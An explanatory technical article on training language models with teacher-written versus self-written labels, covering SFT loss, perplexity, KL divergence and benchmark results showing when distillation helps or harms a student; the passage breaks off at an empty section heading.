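# Training a language model on its own answers or on a stronger model's: distribution mismatch in distillation

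## Two sources of training labels

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers first train it on a huge body of web pages, books and code (pretraining), then train it further to follow instructions or reason well. A common method for this later stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts, pairs each with a target answer, called the label, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make that answer more probable. For a mathematics problem, the label normally contains both the final answer and the written steps before it, called a reasoning trace.

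Human writers once supplied most labels. Models have largely taken over that work, according to Lambert's lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*. The developer therefore has to choose whether the model in training (the student) or a stronger model (the teacher) will write the answers. If the student writes them, the developer draws several answers for each prompt and keeps those that pass a check, a procedure called rejection sampling.

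Teacher-written labels are the usual choice, and the datasets have grown quickly. Lambert puts Stanford Alpaca (2023) at 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and OpenThoughts 3 (2025) at 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. Teacher labels often work well. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model with no instruction or reasoning training, reached 60% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, after fine-tuning on another model's answers to 400,000 prompts. But training on teacher labels can also make a model worse. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), Huang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a related model that already had reasoning training, on a stronger model's solutions to programming problems, and its score on one programming benchmark fell by about ten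 percentage points.

### Probabilities and the SFT loss

Given the text so far, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about the water of Walden Pond that breaks off after "so beautifully". The words "blue" and "clear" are likely to come next, and "refrigerator" is not. To write an answer, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats.

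Since each probability takes the earlier tokens into account, the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. Such products shrink towards zero very fast, so programmers add logarithms instead of multiplying. The SFT loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is this sum with its sign reversed:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the label, $y_{<t}$ is the label tokens before it, and $p$ is the student's probability. The earlier tokens come from the label, so when the student learns to predict the fiftieth token, the forty-nine before it may be nothing like what the student would have written.

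The loss also varies widely across tokens. A label token with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to it, and one with probability 0.02 adds 3.91. The derivative of the loss with respect to the label token's score is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so training pushes that score up by an amount proportional to $1 - p$. This push is close to zero for a token the student would have produced anyway and rises towards its maximum as the token becomes less likely. The formula doesn't account for a token's importance, and *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* points out that the same rule applies to a mathematical operator and a stylistic "therefore".

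### Distillation from text and from probabilities

Distillation is training a student model to match a teacher model. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained the student to match the teacher's whole probability distribution over the possible answers. This distribution contains more information than the right answer alone because it also ranks the alternatives. For a language model, matching it means comparing the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the text.

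Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, extended the idea to complete outputs. They trained a teacher for machine translation, used it to translate the training sentences, and kept the highest-scoring translation it found for each. They then trained a smaller student on those translations with the ordinary loss. Their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher and translated almost as well.

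Most people now use "distillation" to mean supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on text written by the teacher. This method needs only the teacher's text, which a developer can buy from a company that keeps its model's weights private. Matching the teacher's token probabilities requires more access and, as Lambert notes, the teacher and student must share a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. If the developer samples the text from the teacher at random, SFT on that text has, on average, the same objective as matching the full distribution at each position. The full distribution gives a less noisy signal because it includes the probability of every possible token, not only the one sampled.

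### Who wrote the text, and under what conditions

Researchers have two pairs of terms for the origin of a label, and the pairs are easy to confuse.

The terms on-policy and off-policy come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing the next action, here the next token. Text is on-policy if the student's current weights generated it under the prompt used in training, and off-policy otherwise. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, use "on-policy" strictly and count answers from an earlier version of the student as off-policy. A batch of answers that was on-policy when the developer collected it therefore becomes off-policy as the weights change. Asking the teacher to grade the old answers again does not change this, because the text still comes from the older student.

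Text written by the student or an earlier copy of it is on-model, whatever the prompt, and text written by a different model is off-model. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) chose these terms in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* because "off-policy" grouped together kinds of text that had different effects in their experiments. When the student rewrote another model's answer in its own words, the result was off-policy by the usual definition, yet training on it largely preserved the student's abilities.

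*Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, an online research report, instructed several models to talk like a pirate, then trained each model on its own pirate answers with the instruction removed. These labels were off-policy, since hardly any model would write that way under a normal prompt, but they were still on-model because each model had written its own. The training did little or no damage, except on an instruction-following test that directly penalises pirate talk.

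| Label | On-model? | On-policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from the student's current weights, same prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Answer from the student before training began | Yes | No, once the weights have changed |
| Student's answer under a special instruction, then training without it | Yes | No |
| Student's rewrite of a teacher's answer | Yes | No |
| Teacher's own answer | No | No |

On-policy text is a subset of on-model text, and most on-model training data falls outside it. If a developer collects the student's answers once and then trains on them for several days, the training is off-policy after the first update. To stay on-policy, the developer has to sample new text throughout training, as in on-policy distillation, where the student generates the text and the teacher scores each token by the probability it assigns.

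Knowing which model wrote a text is also only a rough guide to how much it differs from the student's own writing, since two models from the same family may write very much alike. In one comparison, de la Fuente and Conmy found that rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B preserved the abilities of a much smaller Qwen student about as well as the student's own rewrites did. Those labels were off-model, but probably not very different from what the student would have written. Determining how different a text is requires a numerical measure.

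### Perplexity

The usual number is perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a given model. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, or equivalently the exponential of the SFT loss per token:

$$\text{PPL} = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})\Big)^{-1/T} = \exp\!\big(L_{\text{SFT}}/T\big)$$

A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave each token in the text a probability of 1. A perplexity of 5 means that it was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

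In an invented example, the prompt is "What is 7 + 5?" The student would write "That is 12", and the teacher writes "That makes 12". Each answer is three tokens long. The probabilities below are all the student's, including those for the teacher's answer.

| | First token | Second token | Third token | SFT loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's answer: That / is / 12 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.69 | 1.26 |
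| Teacher's answer: That / makes / 12 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 4.83 | 5 |

The product of the probabilities is 0.504 for the student's answer and 0.008 for the teacher's. The inverses of their cube roots are about 1.26 and exactly 5. Both answers are correct, but only the teacher's requires a large change to the student. About 81% of the loss on the teacher's answer comes from the word "makes", which has no bearing on the arithmetic. The unfamiliar phrasing also lowers the probability the student gives to the sum, "12", from 0.7 after "That is" to 0.5 after "That makes".

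Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a label, so one very unlikely token can barely change it when the label is long. Suppose a reasoning trace has 1,000 tokens, 999 of them with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.02. Its perplexity is 1.115. Without the unlikely token it would be 1.111. Training still pushes that token's probability up with nearly full strength, so two labels with almost the same perplexity can require rather different changes to the student.

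### Forward and reverse KL

Perplexity compares a model with a text. Researchers compare two models using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. It is not symmetric, so there are two versions. Here, $q$ is the teacher's distribution over the next token, $p$ is the student's, and $j$ is a token in the vocabulary.

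Forward KL averages the gap over what the teacher would write:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_j q(j)\,\log\frac{q(j)}{p(j)}$$

Reverse KL averages it over what the student would write:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_j p(j)\,\log\frac{p(j)}{q(j)}$$

The arithmetic example shows how forward and reverse KL differ. After "That", the student gives "is" a probability of 0.9, "makes" 0.02 and everything else together 0.08. Suppose the teacher gives "makes" 0.6, "is" 0.3 and everything else 0.1. Forward KL is 1.73, almost entirely because of "makes", since it penalises the student for missing words the teacher would write. Reverse KL penalises the student for writing words the teacher would not. It is 0.90, mainly because the student gives "is" too much probability, and "makes" hardly affects it because the student so rarely writes that word.

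SFT on a teacher's text minimizes forward KL, because the average loss equals the forward KL plus the teacher's own uncertainty, which training cannot change. The choice between forward and reverse KL matters most when the student starts far from the teacher or is too small to copy it. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) warn in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that forward KL, by pushing a small student to cover everything the teacher might write, can lead it to give weight to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. Reverse KL tends to avoid this, but it makes the student's answers less varied.

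Over whole answers, forward KL is an average over the teacher's text and reverse KL is an average over the student's. But Zucchet and Linderman (2026) stress in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* that when the divergence is applied at each token, a developer can use either one with text from either model. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, trained students with forward KL on text the students had written. An experiment that changes both the source of the text and the divergence therefore cannot show which change made the difference.

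### The question

A teacher's label can be correct and still suit the student poorly, so checking answers for mistakes doesn't remove all the harm. Huang and colleagues show a programming problem for which the teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, finds the correct strategies but connects them with phrases unlike those of the student, which often opens with "Okay, let's see." SFT trains the student on both the strategies and the phrases. *TMS* (2026), a paper on a variant of SFT, describes a related problem. A student often favours correct answers that differ from the label in wording or intermediate steps, and the loss pulls it towards the label as if those answers were wrong.

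De la Fuente and Conmy came close to isolating the effect of who writes the training labels when correctness is held fixed. They started from one set of answers, had either the student or a different model rewrite the reasoning, and trained the student on each version. The student kept more of its accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, when it had rewritten the reasoning itself.

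## Measured losses when a stronger model writes the labels

### Training Qwen3-8B on GPT-OSS-120B's answers

The ten-point fall that Huang and colleagues reported is one of a series of measurements. They collected 80,000 programming-contest questions from public datasets, 37,000 of them distinct, and replaced the original answers with new ones written by the student, Qwen3-8B, and the teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, which is much larger and better at programming. For each way of producing the answers, they trained a fresh copy of the student for up to nine epochs, or passes through the data.

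The table gives the percentage of problems that each copy solved on two programming benchmarks.

| Training labels | LiveCodeBench-V5 | OJBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.09 | 18.75 |
| Reject-Sampling: the student writes five answers, the teacher picks the best | 54.55 | 18.32 |
| Self-Distillation: the student writes with the teacher's answer in view | 51.50 | 14.22 |
| Teacher-Mix: half the answers from each model | 45.51 | 11.85 |
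| Teacher-Only: the teacher writes every answer | 41.32 | 8.73 |

After training on the teacher's answers, the student lost almost 14 points on LiveCodeBench-V5 and more than half its score on OJBench. Its losses were greatest in coding, the task it was being trained for. Although the training data contained no mathematics, its score barely changed on AIME 2024 and fell by only 2.7 points on AIME 2025.

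The student's own filtered answers avoided most of this damage but gave almost no gain. Across four programming benchmarks, the only improvement from Reject-Sampling was 0.7 points. This is roughly what we would expect from the SFT loss, because the student was already likely to write this text. More surprisingly, the student lost 4.5 points on OJBench with Self-Distillation, even though it wrote every word of those labels.

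Huang and colleagues conclude that the student generally loses more as the teacher writes more. The rows above fit that pattern, but two other datasets complicate it. When the student wrote the reasoning and the teacher wrote only the final answer, the LiveCodeBench-V5 score fell to 35.33, lower than when the teacher wrote everything. When the teacher wrote the reasoning and the student wrote the final answer, the score was 47.90. The reasoning is usually much longer than the final answer, so the amount of teacher text can't fully explain the losses. Changing authors partway through a label may itself do some harm.

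Mistakes in the teacher's answers probably do not explain all of the losses. They could have contributed in programming, where the researchers did not filter the main data for correctness. But training on only the teacher's correct answers to a smaller set of science questions still lowered Qwen3-8B's score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science test, from 60.16 to 55.05. The teacher's ideas probably did not cause the loss in programming either, since the OJBench score rose to 25.43 when the teacher wrote the substance of the reasoning and the student wrote the connecting phrases.

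Answer length is harder to rule out as a cause of the losses. GPT-OSS-120B writes much longer answers than Qwen3-8B, and the researchers cut off the student's reasoning at 40,000 tokens during testing. Even the teacher did better on OJBench when they raised the limit to 64,000. If the student learned to write at the teacher's length, some of its failures may be unfinished answers. All the runs also used the same learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, so a lower rate might have done less damage.

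### Small students and long reasoning traces

In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) found losses in students that started with much less reasoning ability. They trained nine instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. For labels, they used only the correct solutions that DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, wrote for mathematics problems. They repeated the training with six amounts of data, from 8,000 to 220,000 examples, and averaged each student's accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks.

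With 8,000 examples, accuracy fell in all three model families. Qwen2.5-14B dropped from 50% to 45%, and Gemma-3-1B from 24% to about 6%. The students' answers also became much longer.

Most students recovered with more data, and the larger ones needed less of it. Qwen2.5-14B was well above its starting score after 16,000 examples and reached 66% after 32,000. Qwen2.5-1.5B needed 32,000 examples to slightly exceed its starting score. The two weakest students still had not recovered after 220,000 examples. Qwen2.5-0.5B had fallen from 14% to 11%, and Gemma-3-1B from 24% to 15%.

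Luo and colleagues increased the batch size, the number of examples per update, along with the amount of data. By their listed settings, every run had about 3,000 to 4,000 updates, so the recovery did not come from longer training. The smallest dataset had the smallest batches at the same learning rate, which makes each update noisier. Some of the early drop may come from that noise rather than from a shortage of examples.

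In *The Valley of Code Reasoning*, He, Shafique and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in competitive programming. They took two small student models with no previous reasoning training and trained them on increasing amounts of teacher data. Accuracy first dropped, then rose by a similar amount each time the data grew by the same factor.

### Larger teachers and smaller gains

Many experiments compare one teacher with another without showing that a student ended up worse than it started. Their results help a developer choose a teacher, but they support only the weaker claim that one teacher produced a better student than another.

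In a 2025 experiment, a small student, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, scored more than eight points higher on two sets of mathematics problems after training on a mixture of long and short traces than after training on long traces alone. Mixing answers from a large and a smaller teacher raised scores by more than seven points over using the large teacher's answers alone. Luo and colleagues object that the evidence for short traces comes from small datasets of around 8,000 examples, the size at which long traces did the most harm in their own runs.

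The widest comparison of teachers is in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had twenty models answer sets of 100,000 prompts, then trained five small students on the answers. The students had 1.5 to 4 billion weights and had previously only been pretrained. A GPT model compared each student's answers to new prompts with GPT-4's, and the researchers averaged the student's win rates on two benchmarks.

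Within a family, the largest teacher often did worse than a smaller one. In an additional test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 17.9 when trained on answers from Llama-3.1-70B and 16.3 when trained on answers from Llama-3.1-405B. To see how much such scores vary by chance, Xu and colleagues trained another student on four different samples of the prompts, and its scores ranged from 12.5 to 13.4. The 1.6-point gap between the two Llama teachers is only somewhat larger than this 0.9-point range.

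A teacher's usefulness varies irregularly with its size, and small teachers are not better as a rule. The best teacher for Llama-3.1-8B was Qwen2.5-72B, the largest of its family, with a score of 31.0. Qwen2.5-7B reached 21.6 and Qwen2.5-32B reached 20.1.

Xu and colleagues think the missing factor is how well the teacher's text suits the student, and they built a score that combines this with answer quality. Some of their results support this. Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B each learned most from their own instruction-tuned versions, ahead of much larger models. But Qwen2-1.5B did almost as badly with its own instruction-tuned version as with any teacher, so a familiar style doesn't make up for weak answers.

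The judge's preferences also affect these scores. GPT-4 was the worst teacher in one comparison, where training on its answers gave a score of 5.7, against 14.9 for the far smaller Gemma-2-9B. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's answers were shorter and that the judge favoured long ones. If so, the result is weak evidence of how much the students learned.

*Post-Reasoning* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring accuracy. Its method has a model answer first and explain afterwards. Mistral-Small, a student with 24 billion weights, became more accurate when it trained on its own explanations than on a stronger model's. Its own explanations also worked better than its rewording of the stronger model's, and the advantage was largest on GPQA. Mistral-Small is much larger than the student models Xu and colleagues used, so the advantage of familiar text isn't limited to very small models.

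### Students that improve on teacher labels

The best-known success of teacher labels came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released several smaller Qwen and Llama models that it had fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1. Other developers soon built public datasets of traces from large reasoning models. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning on such traces as a practical way to give smaller models strong reasoning ability without reinforcement learning. In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, Hu, Lu and colleagues notably improved the reasoning of a model that had only been pretrained, using fewer than 920 examples.

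Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, measured the gains across several subjects. They had Qwen3-32B solve about 20,000 mathematics problems, kept only the correct solutions, and trained students on them for eight epochs. The students had previously only been pretrained. The table shows each student's score before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

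| Student | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench v2 | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 14.7 → 66.0 | 37.5 → 55.1 | 44.1 → 63.3 | 64.2 → 68.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 12.0 → 47.7 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 39.7 → 48.5 | 54.8 → 56.6 |
| InternLM2.5-20B-Base | 1.7 → 16.7 | 17.6 → 26.0 | 20.9 → 41.4 | 51.1 → 46.9 |

Almost every score rose, including scores in programming and science, which the training data did not cover. The teacher and two of the students belong to the same model family, which might have made the text easy to learn from. But the results were similar when Ren and colleagues replaced the teacher with DeepSeek-R1.

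The students were also trained on human-written solutions to the same problems. These solutions were short and sometimes skipped steps, and Qwen3-14B-Base's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 37.5 to 20.4 after training on them. With short solutions from Qwen3-32B, the score instead rose slightly, from 37.5 to 40.3. The student wrote neither set of solutions, so a loss after training a model on text it didn't write can also come from the poor quality of that text.

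### Losses that disappear with more training

Ren and colleagues tested copies of their students saved throughout training. On most benchmarks, accuracy fell at first, then recovered and passed the starting score. Accuracy recovered quickly in mathematics, but in programming, science and instruction following it often fell further and took longer to recover. The students' answers were longest at about the time their accuracy was lowest, and became shorter as it recovered.

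An experiment that stops early can therefore mistake a temporary dip for a lasting loss. Ren and colleagues compared three schedules for Qwen3-14B-Base, each with 640 updates:

| Schedule | AIME 2024 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.7 | 64.2 |
| 20,000 examples, one pass | 48.0 | 59.8 |
| 2,500 examples, eight passes | 61.7 | 63.4 |
| 20,000 examples, eight passes (larger batches) | 66.0 | 68.9 |

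After one pass over the teacher's solutions, the student followed instructions worse than before training, but after eight passes over the same data it followed them better. Eight passes over 2,500 examples also beat one pass over 20,000 on both tests, so repetition mattered more than variety here.

Longer training does not always help, though. When Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate, held it constant and trained for sixteen epochs, scores fell again on most benchmarks, including mathematics. The smallest student they tried, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, showed marginal gains or losses on every benchmark even late in training.

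Wang (2026), in *TraceForge*, observed a much larger swing. Wang trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on 5,000 examples from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and tested the student five times during training on HumanEval+, a programming benchmark. The scores were 52, 66, 62, 34 and 65. Repeating the test at the low point gave the same result, so the drop was not a scoring error. But this was a single training run, and Wang promotes a data service based on a rival method.

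None of this removes the loss in Qwen3-8B. When Huang and colleagues trained it only on the teacher's answers, its programming scores were still far below their starting level after up to nine epochs. When they trained it on answers that it and the teacher had written together, its scores also dipped but returned to their starting level by the third epoch.

### Conditions that make a loss likely

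The evidence suggests that the risk of a loss is greatest when a small student that is already well trained for the task learns from an unrelated model's long traces. Training on few examples or for few passes increases the risk.

The student's existing skill seems to matter most. Huang and colleagues repeated their programming experiment with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the models DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. It is about the same size as Qwen3-8B but weaker at programming. The teacher was again GPT-OSS-120B, this time with 40,000 examples.

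| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench-V5 | 55.09 → 41.32 | 34.73 → 38.32 |
| LiveCodeBench-V6 | 49.58 → 36.57 | 33.71 → 36.57 |
| LiveCodeBench-Pro | 25.35 → 22.10 | 17.56 → 24.22 |
| OJBench | 18.75 → 8.73 | 5.82 → 11.42 |

The Llama student improved and Qwen3-8B got worse, but they ended up within about three points of each other on every benchmark. This suggests that SFT on the teacher's text brings students of this size to roughly the same level, regardless of where they start. For Qwen3-8B, reaching that level meant losing skills from its earlier training. Huang and colleagues similarly suggest that Qwen3-8B had more to lose because its earlier training was more thorough.

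Their results for the pretrained-only version, Qwen3-8B-Base, fit this account. Training on the teacher's answers improved it, but it remained about eleven points behind Qwen3-8B without this further training. Thinking Machines also used Qwen3-8B-Base in its successful mathematics training. A pretrained-only model has little reasoning skill to lose, so its improvement doesn't show that the same labels would be safe for a model already trained to reason.

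The student's size can change the outcome even when the student is already skilled. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger and more capable reasoning model, gained about one point on LiveCodeBench-Pro and two on OJBench after training on GPT-OSS-120B's answers. Experiments by Luo and colleagues and by Ren and colleagues also show that larger students gain more from long traces.

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, found instead that smaller students gained more from distillation. Across models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights and 19 tasks, it raised the average score of the smaller students by up to 10% and that of the larger ones by only about 1.3%. Their results depended on smoothing the teacher's token scores, so the method was closer to matching probabilities than to SFT on long traces. Small students may therefore struggle with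 long reasoning traces rather than with learning from a teacher in general.

The evidence is mixed on whether a teacher from the student's own family works better. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B got worse with either DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS-120B as its only teacher. With Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, a much larger model from the same family as the student, training on the teacher's answers alone gave a score only about one point lower than training on answers the two models wrote together. But Wang found that Qwen3.5-9B-Base scored 47 on HumanEval+ after training on the reasoning and answers of Qwen3.8-Max, from its own family, compared with 65 after training on those of Claude Fable 5.

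## Unlikely tokens and measures of fit

A student's size, earlier training and relation to the teacher only roughly predict how training on the teacher's labels will affect it. A more direct approach is to measure the probability the student assigns to each token in a label. SFT updates the student most strongly on unlikely tokens, so a small number of them might cause much of any damage from this training.

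### The push from a single token

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, write the effect of one label token as a derivative for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - Q_k$$

Here $z_k$ is the score, or logit, of token $k$, $p_k$ is the student's probability for it, and $Q_k$ is the target, which is 1 for the label token and 0 for all others. The upward push on the label token's score is therefore $1 - p$, where $p$ is that token's probability. The push is 0.1 at a probability of 0.9 and 0.98 at a probability of 0.02, almost ten times as large. Every other token's score falls in proportion to its probability.

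In the invented example about 7 + 5, the three tokens of "That makes 12" get pushes of 0.2, 0.98 and 0.5, so "makes" receives 58% of the total. The same update pushes down the student's preferred word, "is", by 0.9. If the scores moved by exactly these amounts, the probability of "makes" would rise from 0.02 to 0.11 and that of "is" would fall from 0.9 to 0.73. If many other words shared the remaining 0.08, their combined probability would double to 0.16, even though none of them is in the label.

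Real training changes the student's weights rather than changing the scores directly. Because the same weights produce all of the student's text, a push towards one phrase can affect what it writes on other subjects. The push also shrinks as the phrase becomes more likely, falling to 0.4 once its probability reaches 0.6. The connecting words a teacher uses most should therefore have most of their effect early in training, which may be one reason why some students get worse at first and then recover.

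Xie and colleagues point out that a token may be unlikely because the text had other good continuations, or because the student lacks the knowledge the developer wants to teach. Some variants of SFT multiply each token's loss by $p$, which changes the push to $p(1-p)$. The token at 0.02 then gets a push of only about 0.02, and the largest push, 0.25, goes to tokens at 0.5. The smaller push would limit how much "makes" changes the student, but it would also keep the student from learning a theorem it had never seen. Xie and colleagues' own method makes up for the lost push by using a target that blends the student's and the teacher's distributions. It outperformed the other variants across ten combinations of dataset and model.

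### Human solutions and familiar wording

Early evidence that unlikely wording matters came from labels written by people. In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) trained two chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama 2 13B, on up to 1,000 examples from each of five datasets, using either the datasets' human-written solutions or answers from stronger models. The table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy after training on algebra problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. GSM8K contains simpler word problems, which were not in the training data.

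| Training labels | Average length in tokens | MATH algebra | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 18.5 | 41.3 |
| Human solutions | 162 | 20.6 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4's direct answers | 327 | 30.2 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4's step-by-step answers | 452 | 23.9 | 53.3 |

Training on the human solutions barely raised the student's algebra score and lowered its GSM8K score by 15 points, while training on GPT-4's direct answers raised both. Extra detail can't fully explain the advantage, because the longest answers helped less with algebra than the direct ones. The effect also depended on the student. Llama 2 reached 12.6% in algebra with human solutions and 15.0% with GPT-4's direct answers.

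Ren, Wu and Liu proposed that a student learns better from text that is familiar to it, as measured by perplexity. Both students assigned lower perplexity to model-written answers than to human ones, even when a different model had written them. To separate wording from content, they had GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase their own answers, then compared training on the lower- and higher-perplexity versions. Mistral-7B scored 30.3% when trained on GPT-4's algebra answers with a perplexity of 2.10, and 23.1% when trained on the version with a perplexity of 4.66. The lower-perplexity version gave better results in all twelve comparisons, though by only 0.1 points in one. A strained paraphrase may be less clear as well as less familiar, so some of the difference could come from poorer writing.

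The advantage of GPT-4's answers could also have come from GPT-4's greater ability, so Ren, Wu and Liu repeated the comparison without a stronger model. They showed Mistral-7B two of its own correct answers as style examples and had it rewrite the human solutions. On GSM8K, 73.7% of the rewrites passed an automatic check, and training on those alone gave 51.0% accuracy, against 43.4% for the full set of human solutions. In algebra, only 24% passed. Training on these 240 rewrites gave 19.6% accuracy, against 17.4% for the human solutions to the same problems. The algebra gap is only about 17 of the 752 test problems, so the GSM8K result is better evidence.

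In a third experiment, the student wrote a draft and GPT-4 corrected only the mistakes. Mistral-7B scored 31.4% in algebra after training on its corrected drafts, slightly higher than after training on GPT-4's direct answers. On GSM8K, it scored 56.2% with the corrected drafts and 59.7% with the direct answers. Averaged over the five datasets, the corrected drafts had a perplexity of 2.47 and GPT-4's answers 3.81. Despite this fairly large difference, neither kind of training data gave consistently higher accuracy.

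### Leaving unlikely tokens out of the loss

If unlikely tokens cause the damage, removing them from the loss should prevent it. *Clear Minds Think Alike* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested this on instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion weights. The researchers kept the human solutions but calculated each token's perplexity, $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability the starting model gave that token. They excluded from the loss every token with a perplexity above 2.5 ($p$ below 0.4), about a fifth to a quarter of the total.

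The table shows Gemma-2-2B trained on MATH. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions.

| Training on MATH | Tokens removed | MATH | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 28.1 | 58.5 | 74.7 |
| Human solutions | 0% | 21.7 | 19.0 | 29.5 |
| Without tokens below 0.001 | 2.5% | 23.3 | 24.9 | 25.4 |
| Without tokens below 0.04 | 9.3% | 27.0 | 49.7 | 72.9 |
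| Without tokens below 0.4 | 23.8% | 30.3 | 55.4 | 75.3 |
| The student's own correct answers | – | 30.9 | 57.0 | 73.0 |

This is strong evidence for the mechanism because the problems and solutions stayed the same. Removing 9.3% of the tokens undid most of the damage, and removing 23.8% gave almost the same results as training on the student's own answers. But the score of 29.5 on ARC-Challenge is close to guessing on four-option questions, so the student may have stopped answering in the expected format rather than lost its knowledge of science.

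The choice of tokens has to suit the student. When Wu and colleagues used the larger Gemma-2-9B to choose which tokens to remove, they removed a similar share, 21.4%, but the small student scored only 42.0 on GSM8K. The larger model probably gave high probabilities to some tokens that were unlikely for the smaller one.

With these tokens removed, the weights also changed less than in any other run, and a model whose weights change less usually forgets less. A lower learning rate may provide some of the same protection. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that smaller learning rates substantially reduced the loss of general ability when they trained models for specialised subjects. But smaller updates alone don't easily explain why Gemma-2-2B finished above its starting score on MATH when training on the full human solutions had lowered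 that score.

### Wrong answers in familiar text

Familiar text can be useful for training even when it contains mistakes. Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on its own solutions to Python exercises and varied how many were correct. The model scored 60.6% on the exercises when all the solutions were correct and 56.1% when all were incorrect. Its score on GSM8K, a math benchmark, barely changed, from 77.3% to 77.0%. Training on correct human solutions, by contrast, had cut the GSM8K score from 72.6% to 18.5%.

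Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, found that training on traces with wrong final answers could produce higher accuracy on the task itself than training on correct human solutions. Gemma-2-27B-IT, a larger instruction-tuned model, wrote the traces, and the students were pretrained-only models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The researchers sampled up to 64 solutions per problem and sorted them by final answer. The table gives the best accuracy each student reached during training.

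| Student and task | Correct human solutions | Traces with wrong answers | Traces with right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Python exercises | 28 | 45 | 47 |

The final answer was a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning. Chandra and colleagues read twenty traces from Gemma-2-27B-IT, ten with right answers and ten with wrong ones. Four of those with right answers were fundamentally flawed, while six of those with wrong answers had only minor problems. In one counting problem, the model counted some cases twice and still arrived at the correct total. The correctness of the final answer mattered much more in Countdown, a game in which the student must combine given numbers to reach a target exactly. Gemma-2-2B scored 36% after training on traces with right answers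 and 16% after training on traces with wrong ones.

Chandra and colleagues then asked Gemma-2-27B-IT to write traces that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. Gemma-2-2B's starting loss on these traces was 0.59 per token, almost the same as its 0.57 on the good traces and well below its 0.86 on the human solutions. Training on the wrong traces reduced its best MATH score to 8%, less than half its score after training on the human solutions. Low perplexity therefore did not make up for bad reasoning, and perplexity could not be used to tell these traces from the good ones.

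The gains in another of their experiments are harder to attribute to perplexity. Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrased the human solutions, which lowered their perplexity only from 3.996 to 3.873. Yet training on the paraphrases raised Gemma-2-2B's best MATH score from 17% to 20%, and Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%. Either a few important tokens became much more likely while the average hardly changed, or the paraphrases were better in some other way.

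### Scores for choosing a teacher or a trace

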